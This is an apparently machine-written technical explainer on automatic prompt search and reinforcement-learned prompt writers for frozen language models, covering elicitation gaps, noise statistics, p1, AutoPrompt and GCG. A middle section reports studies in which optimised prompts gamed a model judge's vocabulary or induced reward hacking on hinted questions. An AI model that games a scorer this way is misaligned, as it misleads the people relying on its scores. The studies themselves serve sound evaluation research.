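# Automatic prompt search and reinforcement-learned prompts as ways of eliciting what a frozen language model can do

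## Frozen models, prompts and the gap between default and best performance

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a computer search to find text that raises a language model's score on a task. The search changes only the model's input, not the model itself. Some methods swap single words in and out. Others use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions for the first. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used the second approach in *RLPE* and raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 16.8 percentage points on a set of puzzles called Enigmata.

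Developers use these methods because improving a prompt costs less than improving the model. Evaluators use them to measure a model's best performance, which a plain question may understate. Evaluators also need to know why a score rose, since the gain may come from an ability the model already had, or from the prompt itself, the scorer or chance.

### What a frozen model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research, each embedding has 768 numbers. Layers of arithmetic then combine these lists to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In most current models, this is the probability that the token comes next, and software generates text by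 repeatedly picking a token and appending it. BERT instead fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence, also by giving every token a probability.

The weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training sets them, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes them. A frozen model's weights are not changed, so its probabilities depend only on the input. If the same frozen model gets two different scores on the same questions, the difference must come from the prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding software, or chance.

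*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how wording turns a text predictor into a classifier. To classify the review "I love this movie.", one adds "Overall, it was a ___ movie." and compares the probabilities the model gives "good" and "bad" in the blank. If "good" is more probable, the review counts as positive. The added words, called the prompt, affect accuracy and also determine which task the model performs. A different prompt could make it translate the same sentence into French.

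The prompt for a chat model usually consists of a system message and a template for the user's message, with a slot for the question. The prompt can contain instructions, worked examples or both. The task model is the frozen model that answers the filled-in prompt.

### Discrete prompts, soft prompts and access to the model

A discrete prompt consists of real tokens, but it need not be readable. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) found several prompts for judging film reviews, including "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

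A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, each as long as a token embedding, that the experimenter feeds to the model where token embeddings would normally go. Since the entries are ordinary decimal numbers, an optimiser can adjust them by tiny amounts, whereas it can only exchange one token for another. But a soft prompt is hard to read, because almost no point in the embedding space coincides with a token and so the prompt has no exact text equivalent. The method falls between prompting and training: the model's weights stay fixed, but five vectors for BERT already amount to 3,840 trained numbers. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a hybrid class that joins trained vectors to ordinary text.

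The prompts a search can find depend on its access to the task model. If it has access to the weights, it can compute gradients, which show how to change each input number slightly to improve the result. Soft prompts and the token search of Shin and colleagues both need gradients. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, note that this rules out both methods for a model available only through a company's interface. Some interfaces return output probabilities, so a search can detect that a new prompt raised the probability of the right answer from 10% to 30%, even if a wrong answer is still more likely. If the interface returns only text, the only feedback is usually whether each answer was right, which is enough for Singhal and colleagues' method.

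### Defining the gap

Let q be a question, y the task model's response and R(q, y) a scorer that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For a prompt p, Singhal and colleagues define

Acc(p) = the average of R(q, y) over all questions the task can produce and over the responses the model samples under p.

The default score is Acc(p₀), where p₀ is a plain starting prompt. How plain that prompt is varies, so a default score means little unless the prompt is reported with it. On Enigmata, Singhal and colleagues left the system message empty and gave the model the question unchanged. On PlanBench, a set of block-stacking problems, their starting prompt already included the rules and a worked example.

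A prompt search aims to find the prompt p that maximises Acc(p). It can only estimate Acc(p) from a sample of questions, and a prompt may do well on that sample by luck. The elicited score is therefore the score of the best prompt the search found, measured on questions that were not used in the search.

Now fix a class C of allowed prompts. The elicitation gap is

gap(C) = (the maximum of Acc(p) over all p in C) − Acc(p₀).

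Finding that maximum by trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ different prompts of just five tokens. A search scores a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and returns the best one it finds, p̂. Because p̂ belongs to C, Acc(p̂) cannot exceed the maximum, so Acc(p̂) − Acc(p₀) is a lower bound on the gap. The measured gain is only an estimate of this bound and can exceed the true gap, because the test questions are finite and the responses are random. A search gives no comparable upper bound. Even if it finds no improvement, there may be a good prompt among those it never tried.

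Zhong and colleagues' results show how loose the bound can be. They tested BERT on LAMA, a benchmark that asks it to complete facts such as "Dante was born in ___". On the two relations that link countries with their capitals, hand-written prompts scored 68.0%. The researchers then trained soft prompts, starting from the embeddings of the words in those hand-written prompts, and these scored 59.6%. The class of soft prompts contained one that scored 68.0%, because the search started from it, but the search ended on a worse one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for these relations and that gradient descent rarely finds them.

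The size of the gap depends on the prompt class C, since adding prompts to C can raise the maximum but never lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the prompts a class contains from those a particular optimiser finds, which separates two effects of a limited budget. Capping prompt length shrinks the class and perhaps the gap, while capping queries leaves the gap unchanged but reduces how much of it the search closes.

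The starting prompt, p₀, affects the gap most directly, because its score is subtracted from the best score. Shin and colleagues warned that badly built prompts produce artificially low performance. A low default score then makes the gain look more impressive. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists mistakes that one standard piece of text could fix, such as not having the current date or a description of how the tools work. It calls such failures "spurious", as opposed to "real" failures, which have no obvious fix. A gap made up of spurious failures is mostly evidence that p₀ was carelessly written.

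Evaluators use "elicitation gap" more broadly than the definition above, which varies only the prompt and holds tools, scaffolding and sampling constant. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, traces the idea to METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and counts the effects of tools and scaffolding (software that runs the model in a loop) as part of the gap. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also counts sampling many answers and picking the best, and equates the gains from elicitation with those from five to twenty times more training compute. These additions can improve performance far more than changes in wording. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of software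 flaw and, with new scaffolding, 71% in a single attempt.

The broader use is one-sided in the same way. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that there will always be some further way to improve a score, which leaves no clear point to stop trying. *Frontier Lag* describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

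### From hand-written templates to trained prompt writers

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A model that writes prompts is a policy, and each prompt is an action. The reward is the action's score, here usually the task model's accuracy under the prompt. A policy-gradient method samples several prompts, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights so that prompts with above-average reward become more probable. It computes gradients only for the policy, so querying the task model is enough.

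Early prompts were written by hand. Petroni and colleagues built LAMA from such templates in 2019 and presented BERT's score as a lower bound on the facts it encodes, since better wording might elicit more. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues generated prompts by mining text and paraphrasing, while Shin and colleagues used gradients to choose the tokens. Zhong and colleagues, along with several other groups, moved to soft prompts in 2021. In 2022, RLPrompt trained a policy to compose discrete prompts, and APE had a language model propose whole instructions and kept those that scored best. GEPA, from 2025, uses a language model to read the task model's failures and revise the prompt, without training either model. *PRL* (2025) instead trained a language model to write prompts, using a frozen model's answers under each prompt to compute the reward. The prompt writer that Singhal and colleagues introduced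 in 2026 also reads transcripts of the task model's attempts before it writes.

### What a higher score may mean

The lower bound derived above applies only to a score. Shin and colleagues made the stronger claim that prompting gives a lower bound on what the model "knows". Unchanged weights are not enough to support this claim, because a search picks its prompt using training examples, and information from those examples can end up in the prompt. A better score can therefore draw on either of the two kinds of knowledge that Biddulph and Carroll (2026) distinguish in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*: weight-based knowledge, which training stores in the parameters, and prompt-based knowledge, which arrives as text in the input.

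Zhong and colleagues tested how much the prompt itself might contribute to correct answers. They first fitted simple statistical models to the training facts, with no language model involved. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation got 17.3% of LAMA right, and a classifier that looked at the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. They then optimised soft prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which can encode no facts, and it still got some answers right. Discrete prompts can also exploit regularities in the training facts. A prompt that AutoPrompt found for the relation "position held" made the ordinary, trained BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

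To see how this affected the headline gains, the researchers called a fact "easy" if it could be predicted by the word-based classifier, or by a BERT whose embeddings or weights had been randomised before it was fine-tuned on the same training facts. They called all other facts "hard". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
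| Mined and paraphrased | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient-guided tokens (AutoPrompt) | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's gain over the hand-written prompts falls from 11.1 points to 2.4 on the hard facts. The soft prompts' gain falls from 17.5 points to 8.7, which suggests that they drew more out of BERT as well as absorbing more from the training data. The split between easy and hard facts separates these two effects only roughly, because BERT may well encode many of the easy facts, and Zhong and colleagues admit that a cleverer statistical model might predict some of the hard ones. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the models under test.

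These proportions do not carry over to every kind of prompt. An instruction to check each step of a calculation, for example, contains no answers. Worked examples are harder to classify, and *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two effects they can have. In task recognition, the examples only indicate which familiar task is wanted. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", for instance, point to sentiment classification. In task learning, the model learns a mapping it has not seen before, such as one that replaces the usual labels with arbitrary symbols.

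A model's default score cannot show whether an ability is latent or absent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two cases can look identical before fine-tuning and that both can improve afterwards. The same ambiguity affects prompts.

A prompt may also raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, without making the task model any better at the task. Wahi reports a production system in which another language model judged the reasons given for flagging defects. A revised prompt that used the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

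Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built such flaws into their tests. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to responses that followed the hint. They define "reward hacking" as behaviour that raises the reward while lowering true performance, a stricter standard than Wahi's, which also covers cases where true performance stays flat. Across their three test environments, GEPA's prompts generally raised the rate of hacking and lowered true performance, a drop the researchers could detect because they measured true performance separately from the reward. They had explicitly told the optimiser model to write reward-hacking strategies into the prompt, because the models they tried seemed to avoid suggesting any. The result therefore shows that a prompt can induce reward hacking, but not how often an ordinary search would find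 such a prompt.

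## Setting up the search: the score, the data and whether prompts matter for the task

Before a search begins, the experimenter chooses a scorer, a starting prompt, the questions and a budget. A poor choice can produce an apparent gain where there is none, or hide a real one in noise. Even with good choices, performance on some tasks barely depends on the prompt, and a test that takes fairly little compute can often show this in advance.

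### Choosing the scorer

An exact-match scorer compares the response with a stored answer. A program check runs code on the response, such as unit tests or algebra software that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. A model judge is a second language model that decides whether the response agrees with a reference answer. Exact match takes the least compute, but it marks correct answers wrong if they are in an unexpected form. The whole gain from a search may then come from getting the task model to write answers in the form the scorer accepts.

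Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much of the apparent effect of prompts comes from the scorer. They tested seven models with 12 wordings of the same instructions. One common scorer compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With this scorer, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A prompt search that used the probability scorer and started from a bad wording could have shown a large gain that came nearly all from the scorer.

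On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues found that rules backed by algebra software gave scores as stable as a model judge's. Model judges also add noise, since their choices can change when their prompt is reworded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judging prompts with the same meaning on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate of agreement precisely, but the result is reason enough to keep the judge's prompt fixed throughout a search.

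The score can also reward qualities other than accuracy. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) measured the flip rate, the share of cases where the model's answer changes when the prompt is paraphrased. Their search maximised a weighted sum of accuracy and stability. This lowered the flip rate but sometimes modestly reduced accuracy.

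### The starting prompt, the questions and the budget

The starting prompt determines the default score, and default scores are not reliably comparable between papers. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They reported a score of 27.33% before optimisation. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, used published implementations and settings with the same model and test, and reported 47.33% before optimisation. This 20-point difference is larger than the gain either paper reported from GEPA on that test, which was 4.67 points for Agrawal and colleagues and 12 for Chen.

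Researchers usually split the questions into three sets. Training questions supply the reward or the failures that guide new prompts, validation questions decide which candidate wins, and test questions give the elicited score. The validation set has to resemble the test set, because the search keeps whatever does well on it. On AIME, Chen had 45 validation questions. When he used only the first 15, the winning prompt scored 73.3% on them and 46.0% on the test. With 15 questions drawn at random, the figures were 66.7% and 55.3%, and with all 45 they were 55.6% and 53.3%. These are single runs, and each question in a set of 15 is worth almost seven points. Part of each drop also comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, which inflates the winner's validation score.

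Researchers count the budget in rollouts. A rollout is one scored run of the task model on one question under one candidate prompt, though conventions differ. Agrawal and colleagues count a run of a whole system as one rollout, even if it calls a model several times. Chen also counts each call to the model that proposes prompts, so testing I candidates on n validation questions takes (n + 1) × I rollouts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, testing 20 candidates on 50 questions took 1,020 rollouts. GEPA's budget on the same benchmark was 6,871 rollouts, and GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation.

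### Separating real differences from noise

A search with a fixed budget can find a better prompt only if the candidates' scores differ by more than chance would produce. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a formula that explains why prompt optimisation works on some tasks and stalls on others.

Suppose a search tests N candidate prompts on the same K questions and samples M responses to each question under each prompt. Let a(n,k) be the probability that the task model answers question k correctly under prompt n. The prompt's true score on these questions, A(n), is the average of a(n,k) over the K questions. Its measured score, S(n), is the fraction of its KM responses that are correct.

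A response that is correct with probability a scores 1 or 0, with variance a(1 − a). For independent responses the variances add up, and dividing the total by KM divides its variance by (KM)². Therefore

Var S(n) = M × Σₖ a(n,k)(1 − a(n,k)) / (KM)² = v(n) / (KM),

where v(n) is the average of a(n,k)(1 − a(n,k)) over the questions and can never exceed 1/4.

The spread of the N measured scores is the average of S(n)² minus the square of their mean. The expected value of S(n)² is A(n)² + v(n)/(KM). The mean of all N scores is less noisy, so the expected value of its square is Ā² + v̄/(NKM), where bars denote averages over the prompts. Subtracting gives

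expected variance of measured scores = (1/N) Σₙ (A(n) − Ā)² + ((N − 1)/N) × v̄/(KM).

The sum over squared differences is the prompt variance, which reflects real differences between the prompts. The part with v̄ is the response noise. Doubling the number of responses halves the response noise, whether the extra responses come from new questions or repeats of old ones. Of the two, only new questions can change the prompt variance.

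### Why optimisation worked on IFBench and stalled on AIME

Gao and colleagues used one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the frozen task model and trained another to write prompts for it. They compared AIME with IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise constraints such as word limits. They trained on 64 IFBench questions and tested on 294 others whose constraints did not appear in the training questions. They also trained on the 30 AIME questions from 2024 and tested on the 30 from 2025. At each training step, the prompt writer produced 16 prompts, and the task model answered every training question once or twice with each prompt. With two responses per question, collecting the rewards for one step took about 1,400 seconds.

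On IFBench the training reward rose steadily, and test accuracy increased from 35.03% to 39.46%. On AIME the reward stayed flat, and test accuracy went from 47.03% to 47.24%. GEPA, which revises prompts quite differently, also improved accuracy on IFBench (39.12%) but not on AIME (46.87%).

To find the cause, the researchers took 16 prompts from the untrained prompt writer and sampled 128 responses per question under each. The variance between prompts was well above the response noise on IFBench but below it on AIME, so the top-scoring prompt on AIME had often scored highest by chance.

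They then trained on ten AIME questions one at a time, with 32 responses per prompt and three runs per question. The reward rose on questions with high prompt variance, and the gain grew roughly in line with that variance. Because the gains were measured on the training question itself, they show that the reward could steer the prompt writer, but not that the resulting prompt helps on other questions.

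The full set of 30 contains the same questions that the prompt writer could learn from singly, but different questions favour different prompts, so the differences can cancel out in the average. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 points on each question, but both average 60%. Sampling more responses cannot separate them, because their true averages are equal.

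The effect of adding questions depends on how far their preferences agree. Let s be the average prompt variance on a single question, and c the average covariance between two questions, which is positive if prompts that help one tend to help the other. For a typical set of K questions,

prompt variance = s/K + (1 − 1/K) × c.

If M is fixed, the response noise falls as 1/K. With c = 0, the prompt variance falls at the same rate, so the ratio of signal to noise stays constant. Gao and colleagues found a constant ratio on IFBench and a falling one on AIME. A falling ratio requires a negative c, which means that prompts that did better on some AIME questions tended to do worse on others. They call IFBench "homogeneous" because a prompt that works well on one question tends to work well on others. But by this formula, that tendency would make the ratio rise with K. A constant ratio fits a benchmark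 where how well a prompt works on one question is mostly unrelated to how well it works on others.

Such conflicts also occur between whole tasks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) draws on about 20,000 records from optimisation runs, each containing a prompt, a question and whether the answer was correct. The same kinds of edit helped some groups of tasks and harmed others.

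### Training on two questions

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, also called p1, is to train only on questions that separate the prompts. It works as follows:

1. Sample a set of candidate prompts from the untrained prompt writer.
2. Run the task model many times on every training question under every candidate.
3. For each possible pair of questions, compute the variance of the candidates' measured scores and subtract the estimated response noise.
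4. Keep the pair with the largest remainder and train the prompt writer on it.

The default is two questions, and 30 questions give 435 pairs to compare. The subtraction matters because response noise is greatest on questions the model solves half the time, so the raw variance would favour these even if prompts made no difference. The researchers decided against the signal-to-noise ratio, which is unstable and favours questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

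The table shows test accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and the numbers in brackets identify the training questions.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 47.03 | 54.38 | 40.68 | 27.89 |
| GEPA, 30 questions | 46.87 | 54.22 | 40.57 | 27.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, 30 questions | 47.24 | 54.58 | 40.26 | 27.04 |
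| p1, two questions [1, 23] | 54.01 | 62.24 | 45.42 | 29.40 |
| p1, two questions [17, 27] | 50.10 | 57.24 | 42.34 | 28.27 |
| p1, one question [25] | 44.95 | 51.25 | 38.59 | 26.09 |

Each score averages 64 responses per question. On a 30-question AIME, response noise therefore gives a standard error of about one point or less, too small to explain the seven-point gain from questions 1 and 23. GEPA did not benefit from using the same two questions as its training or validation set. The best prompt also raised the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a larger model from the same family, without further training.

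The method's results depend on which questions it keeps. The other pair gave less than half the gain on AIME 2025, and training on question 25 alone produced a prompt worse than the default. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the task model, the best pair added only 1.35 points on AIME 2025 and lowered the February HMMT score by half a point.

On IFBench, filtering lowered the score. Training on all 64 questions gave 39.46%, compared with 37.41% for 16 questions, 35.71% for four and 35.37% for one, which is barely above the default of 35.03%. The training reward rose by 0.15 with all 64 questions but by 0.38 with one, a clear case of overfitting. Filtering therefore suits tasks where the full set gives almost no signal. It also takes a lot of computation. If the filter uses as many responses as the variance analysis did, it needs 61,440 before training starts (16 prompts × 30 questions × 128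 responses).

### How many responses a comparison needs

Suppose one prompt has a true accuracy of 50% and another 55%. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the "power" of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal prompts. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of independent responses needed for each prompt is

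n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Giving 16 candidates 1,560 responses each takes 24,960 rollouts, more than 13 times the 1,839 that Agrawal and colleagues allowed GEPA on AIME. But 1,560 responses per prompt is enough for only one planned comparison. Testing 15 new prompts against the starting prompt creates 15 chances of a false positive, and a standard correction (dividing the 5% significance threshold by 15) raises the requirement to about 2,840 responses per prompt, or some 45,000 in all.

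In the AIME runs with one response per question, each candidate got 30 responses per step, so its score had a standard error of up to nine points. Reinforcement learning can tolerate some of this noise because it doesn't have to determine which candidate is better in every comparison, and a weak but consistent signal accumulates over many steps. On AIME the signal was evidently too weak even for reinforcement learning.

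Testing every prompt on the same questions reduces the number of responses needed. The figure of 1,560 assumes that each response comes from a new question, so chance differences in question difficulty add noise. On a shared set, these differences largely cancel, and v̄ is smaller when questions vary in difficulty. If the model solves half the questions 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, its average is still 50%, but v̄ is 0.09 instead of 0.25, and about 560 responses per prompt are enough.

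*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives comparable figures for pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, a difference must be at least 11 points to be significant if the comparison doesn't match the models' results by question and uses one response per question from each model. Matching results by question and averaging many responses lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

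Repeated sampling reduces what Wang calls prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of responses, but not data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions drawn. The formula from *p1* holds the questions fixed, so it leaves out data noise. Asking 30 AIME questions 52 times each yields 1,560 responses and a precise score on those questions, but it doesn't show whether the better prompt would also score higher on next year's exam.

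### Checking whether prompts matter before searching

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, show why it is worth checking first whether prompts matter for the task. They ran six optimisation methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the final prompt scored below the plain starting prompt. On one task, though, all six methods beat the starting prompt, by up to 6.8 points. The researchers conclude that optimisation helps only if the task rewards an output format that the model can produce but does not use by default. In other words, there has to be headroom, meaning that a better prompt could recover part of the missing score.

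Their quick test for headroom tries 10 to 20 candidate prompts on 20 questions and applies a threshold of two points. That threshold is too small for answers marked only right or wrong. With one response to each question, the standard error of a prompt's score can reach 11 points, so the best of 10 equally good prompts would usually clear the threshold by luck.

A sounder check uses fewer prompts and more responses. It could compare eight prompts that differ in substance, including the starting prompt, by sampling ten responses to each of 30 questions under every prompt, for 2,400 rollouts in total. If the eight were equally good, response noise would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.7 points at most, and the standard deviation would exceed 3.8 points no more than about one time in twenty. An observed standard deviation of five points would therefore be good evidence of real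 differences between the prompts. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance would put the true standard deviation at about 4.2 points.

The noise has to be estimated from the responses. The natural estimate replaces each a(n,k) with the observed fraction correct, but on average this is too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) corrects the bias. The check needs at least two responses per question, because with one the estimate is always zero.

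A large spread in scores across prompts shows that the prompt matters, but not that a better prompt exists. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmful prompts, and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10% by mixing trivia into the instructions. A set of prompts that included the resulting prompt would have a large spread even if there were no headroom. Only prompts that beat the starting prompt are evidence of headroom. A second scorer can show whether they improve the answers or only their format.

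If the result is flat, prompts like those in the sample probably differ little in average score for this task model, scorer and set of questions. A search that proposes similar prompts and scores them on the same questions will probably be wasted. Differences too small for the check to detect may remain, and large differences on single questions may cancel out in the average. The experimenter can look for such cancellation in the same 2,400 responses by computing the prompt variance for each question separately. If the variance is high on some questions, a filter like p1, or the one in RLPE that drops questions on which the prompt makes no difference, may recover a signal.

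A flat result also doesn't rule out a much better prompt of a kind that nobody sampled. On AIME, the 16 prompts from the untrained writer were hard to tell apart, and full training brought no improvement. Yet two well-chosen questions were enough to find a prompt that scored seven points above the default. The untrained writer's prompts tended to describe an expert who reasons with rigour and elegance, whereas the winning prompt was an instruction to write down every doubt and dead end. The outcome can also change with the task model. GEPA didn't improve Qwen3-4B's score on AIME, but it raised Qwen3-8B's by 12 points in Chen's single run.

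## Searching over tokens with gradients

Even when a better prompt exists, it can be hard to find. Testing all 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, at a million per second, would take about ten billion years. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, where the best prompt is the one with the lowest loss, a number that falls as the right answers become more probable. Deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length brings the loss below a given level is NP-complete, even for a task with a single question. Unless P = NP, which is thought unlikely, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses models specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it concerns the worst case, and good prompts for ordinary models may be much easier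 to find.

### How a gradient ranks the whole vocabulary

A five-token prompt allows about 250,000 single-token swaps, and testing each one means running the model again. With a gradient, a search can rank them all after one forward and one backward pass. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to a token's embedding, whereas a swap replaces the whole embedding. The search therefore estimates a swap's effect by assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change.

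Let x be the embedding of the token now in the prompt, w the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of log p(y | prompt) with respect to x, where y is the right answer. The straight-line guess, or first-order estimate, is

change in log p(y | prompt) ≈ (w − x)ᵀg = wᵀg − xᵀg.

Here wᵀg means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Since xᵀg is the same for every replacement, wᵀg alone determines the ranking.

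AutoPrompt, the method of Shin and colleagues, uses this ranking to decide which tokens to test:

1. Place a few "trigger" tokens between the question and the blank that the model fills in. The same trigger tokens serve every question, and they all start as the model's placeholder for a blank.
2. Run a batch of training examples and compute the gradient at one trigger position.
3. Compute wᵀg for every token in the vocabulary and shortlist the k highest, with k between 10 and 100.
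4. Put each shortlisted token into the prompt, measure the actual probability of the right answers on a separate batch, and keep the best.
5. Repeat with further batches and positions, check each new prompt on held-out development questions, and return the best prompt found.

Ranking the vocabulary takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward run. The exact test in step 4 takes k more forward runs, so a swap needs about a hundred runs at most, compared with 50,000 for testing every token at that position.

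### A toy swap

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with a two-number embedding, and the prompt has one trigger token, "so". Two models both give the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 50% with "so" as the trigger. If the trigger's embedding is (a, b), model A has z = a + 2b and model B has z = a + 2b − a²/2. At "so", both models have the same gradient, (0.5, 1), and therefore give the same estimates.

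| Token | Embedding | Estimate wᵀg | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| overall | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 95% | 92% |
| plot | (4, 0) | 2.0 | 98% | 2% |

The estimate ranks "plot" first. This is right for model A but badly wrong for model B, where the curved term a²/2 is zero at "so" and large at "plot". A search that simply chose the top-ranked token would cut the probability in model B from 50% to 2%. With k = 2, AutoPrompt would test both candidates and keep "overall". Even when the ranking is right, the size of the estimate is unreliable, because a gain of 1.5 in log-probability would raise a probability of 50% to more than 200%.

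The error tends to grow with the distance between the two embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (2024) uses gradients to find "glitch" tokens, which a model handles abnormally. It treats the accuracy of this estimate as the core problem and restricts each step to nearby tokens.

### What AutoPrompt achieved

Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on BERT and on RoBERTa, a larger model of the same kind. Their main classification task was SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The linear classifier is a simple model trained on the frozen model's internal activations.

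| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 96.7 |

The trigger tokens account for only part of these gains. The hand-written prompt counted a review as positive if "fantastic" was more probable in the blank than "terrible". AutoPrompt could add up the probabilities of several words for each label, and it chose those words with a classifier trained on labelled reviews. In validation tests, using three words per label instead of one added about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the number of trigger tokens made little difference. RoBERTa's 10-point gain is larger than AutoPrompt's whole lead over the hand-written prompt, so much of the improvement may come from a better way of turning word probabilities into labels.

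Shin and colleagues measured a 12-point gain over the hand-written prompts on LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge. They banned proper nouns and every answer in the training data from the trigger tokens to keep the search from putting answers in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues later showed that the prompts could still exploit regularities in the training facts.

The change in accuracy also varied widely between relations. Accuracy rose from under 1% with the hand-written prompt to 55% for the genre of music an artist plays, but fell from 74% to 40% for the country a city is the capital of.

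Another experiment shows that a high score can reflect a different ability from the one being tested. Shin and colleagues gave BERT sentences that stated a fact and asked it to extract the fact. With AutoPrompt's prompts, 91% of its answers were right. They then replaced the true facts with false ones, such as changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and ran the search again. Accuracy fell to 56%, so many of the original answers had come from facts BERT already encoded rather than from the sentence. A supervised extraction system scored about 58% on both versions.

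Neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance on two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Shin and colleagues declined to conclude that BERT lacked these abilities.

### Greedy coordinate search and ADAPT

*LatentPrompt* (2025) notes that the evidence for AutoPrompt comes mainly from small models such as BERT. A related method from 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), applies the same estimate to models that generate text. One use of GCG is feature visualisation, in which researchers search for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model to help them work out what that part represents.

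GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token in use and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector therefore has an entry for every possible replacement, equal to wᵀg, where w is the replacement's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to the current token's embedding. One backward pass computes these entries for every position in the prompt. GCG then picks a position at random, draws a random batch of replacements from the k best-ranked tokens, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the best. Unlike AutoPrompt, it tests a random sample from a long shortlist.

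*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested how well this works on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The targets were latents, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had learned. Each latent ideally corresponds to one concept, such as magnets.

The gradient predicted only roughly which tokens would improve a prompt. Among the shortlisted tokens that did, high-ranked ones were hardly more common than low-ranked ones, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. The researchers also tried tokens that Gemma predicted as likely at that point in the text. Many of these improved the prompt despite very poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

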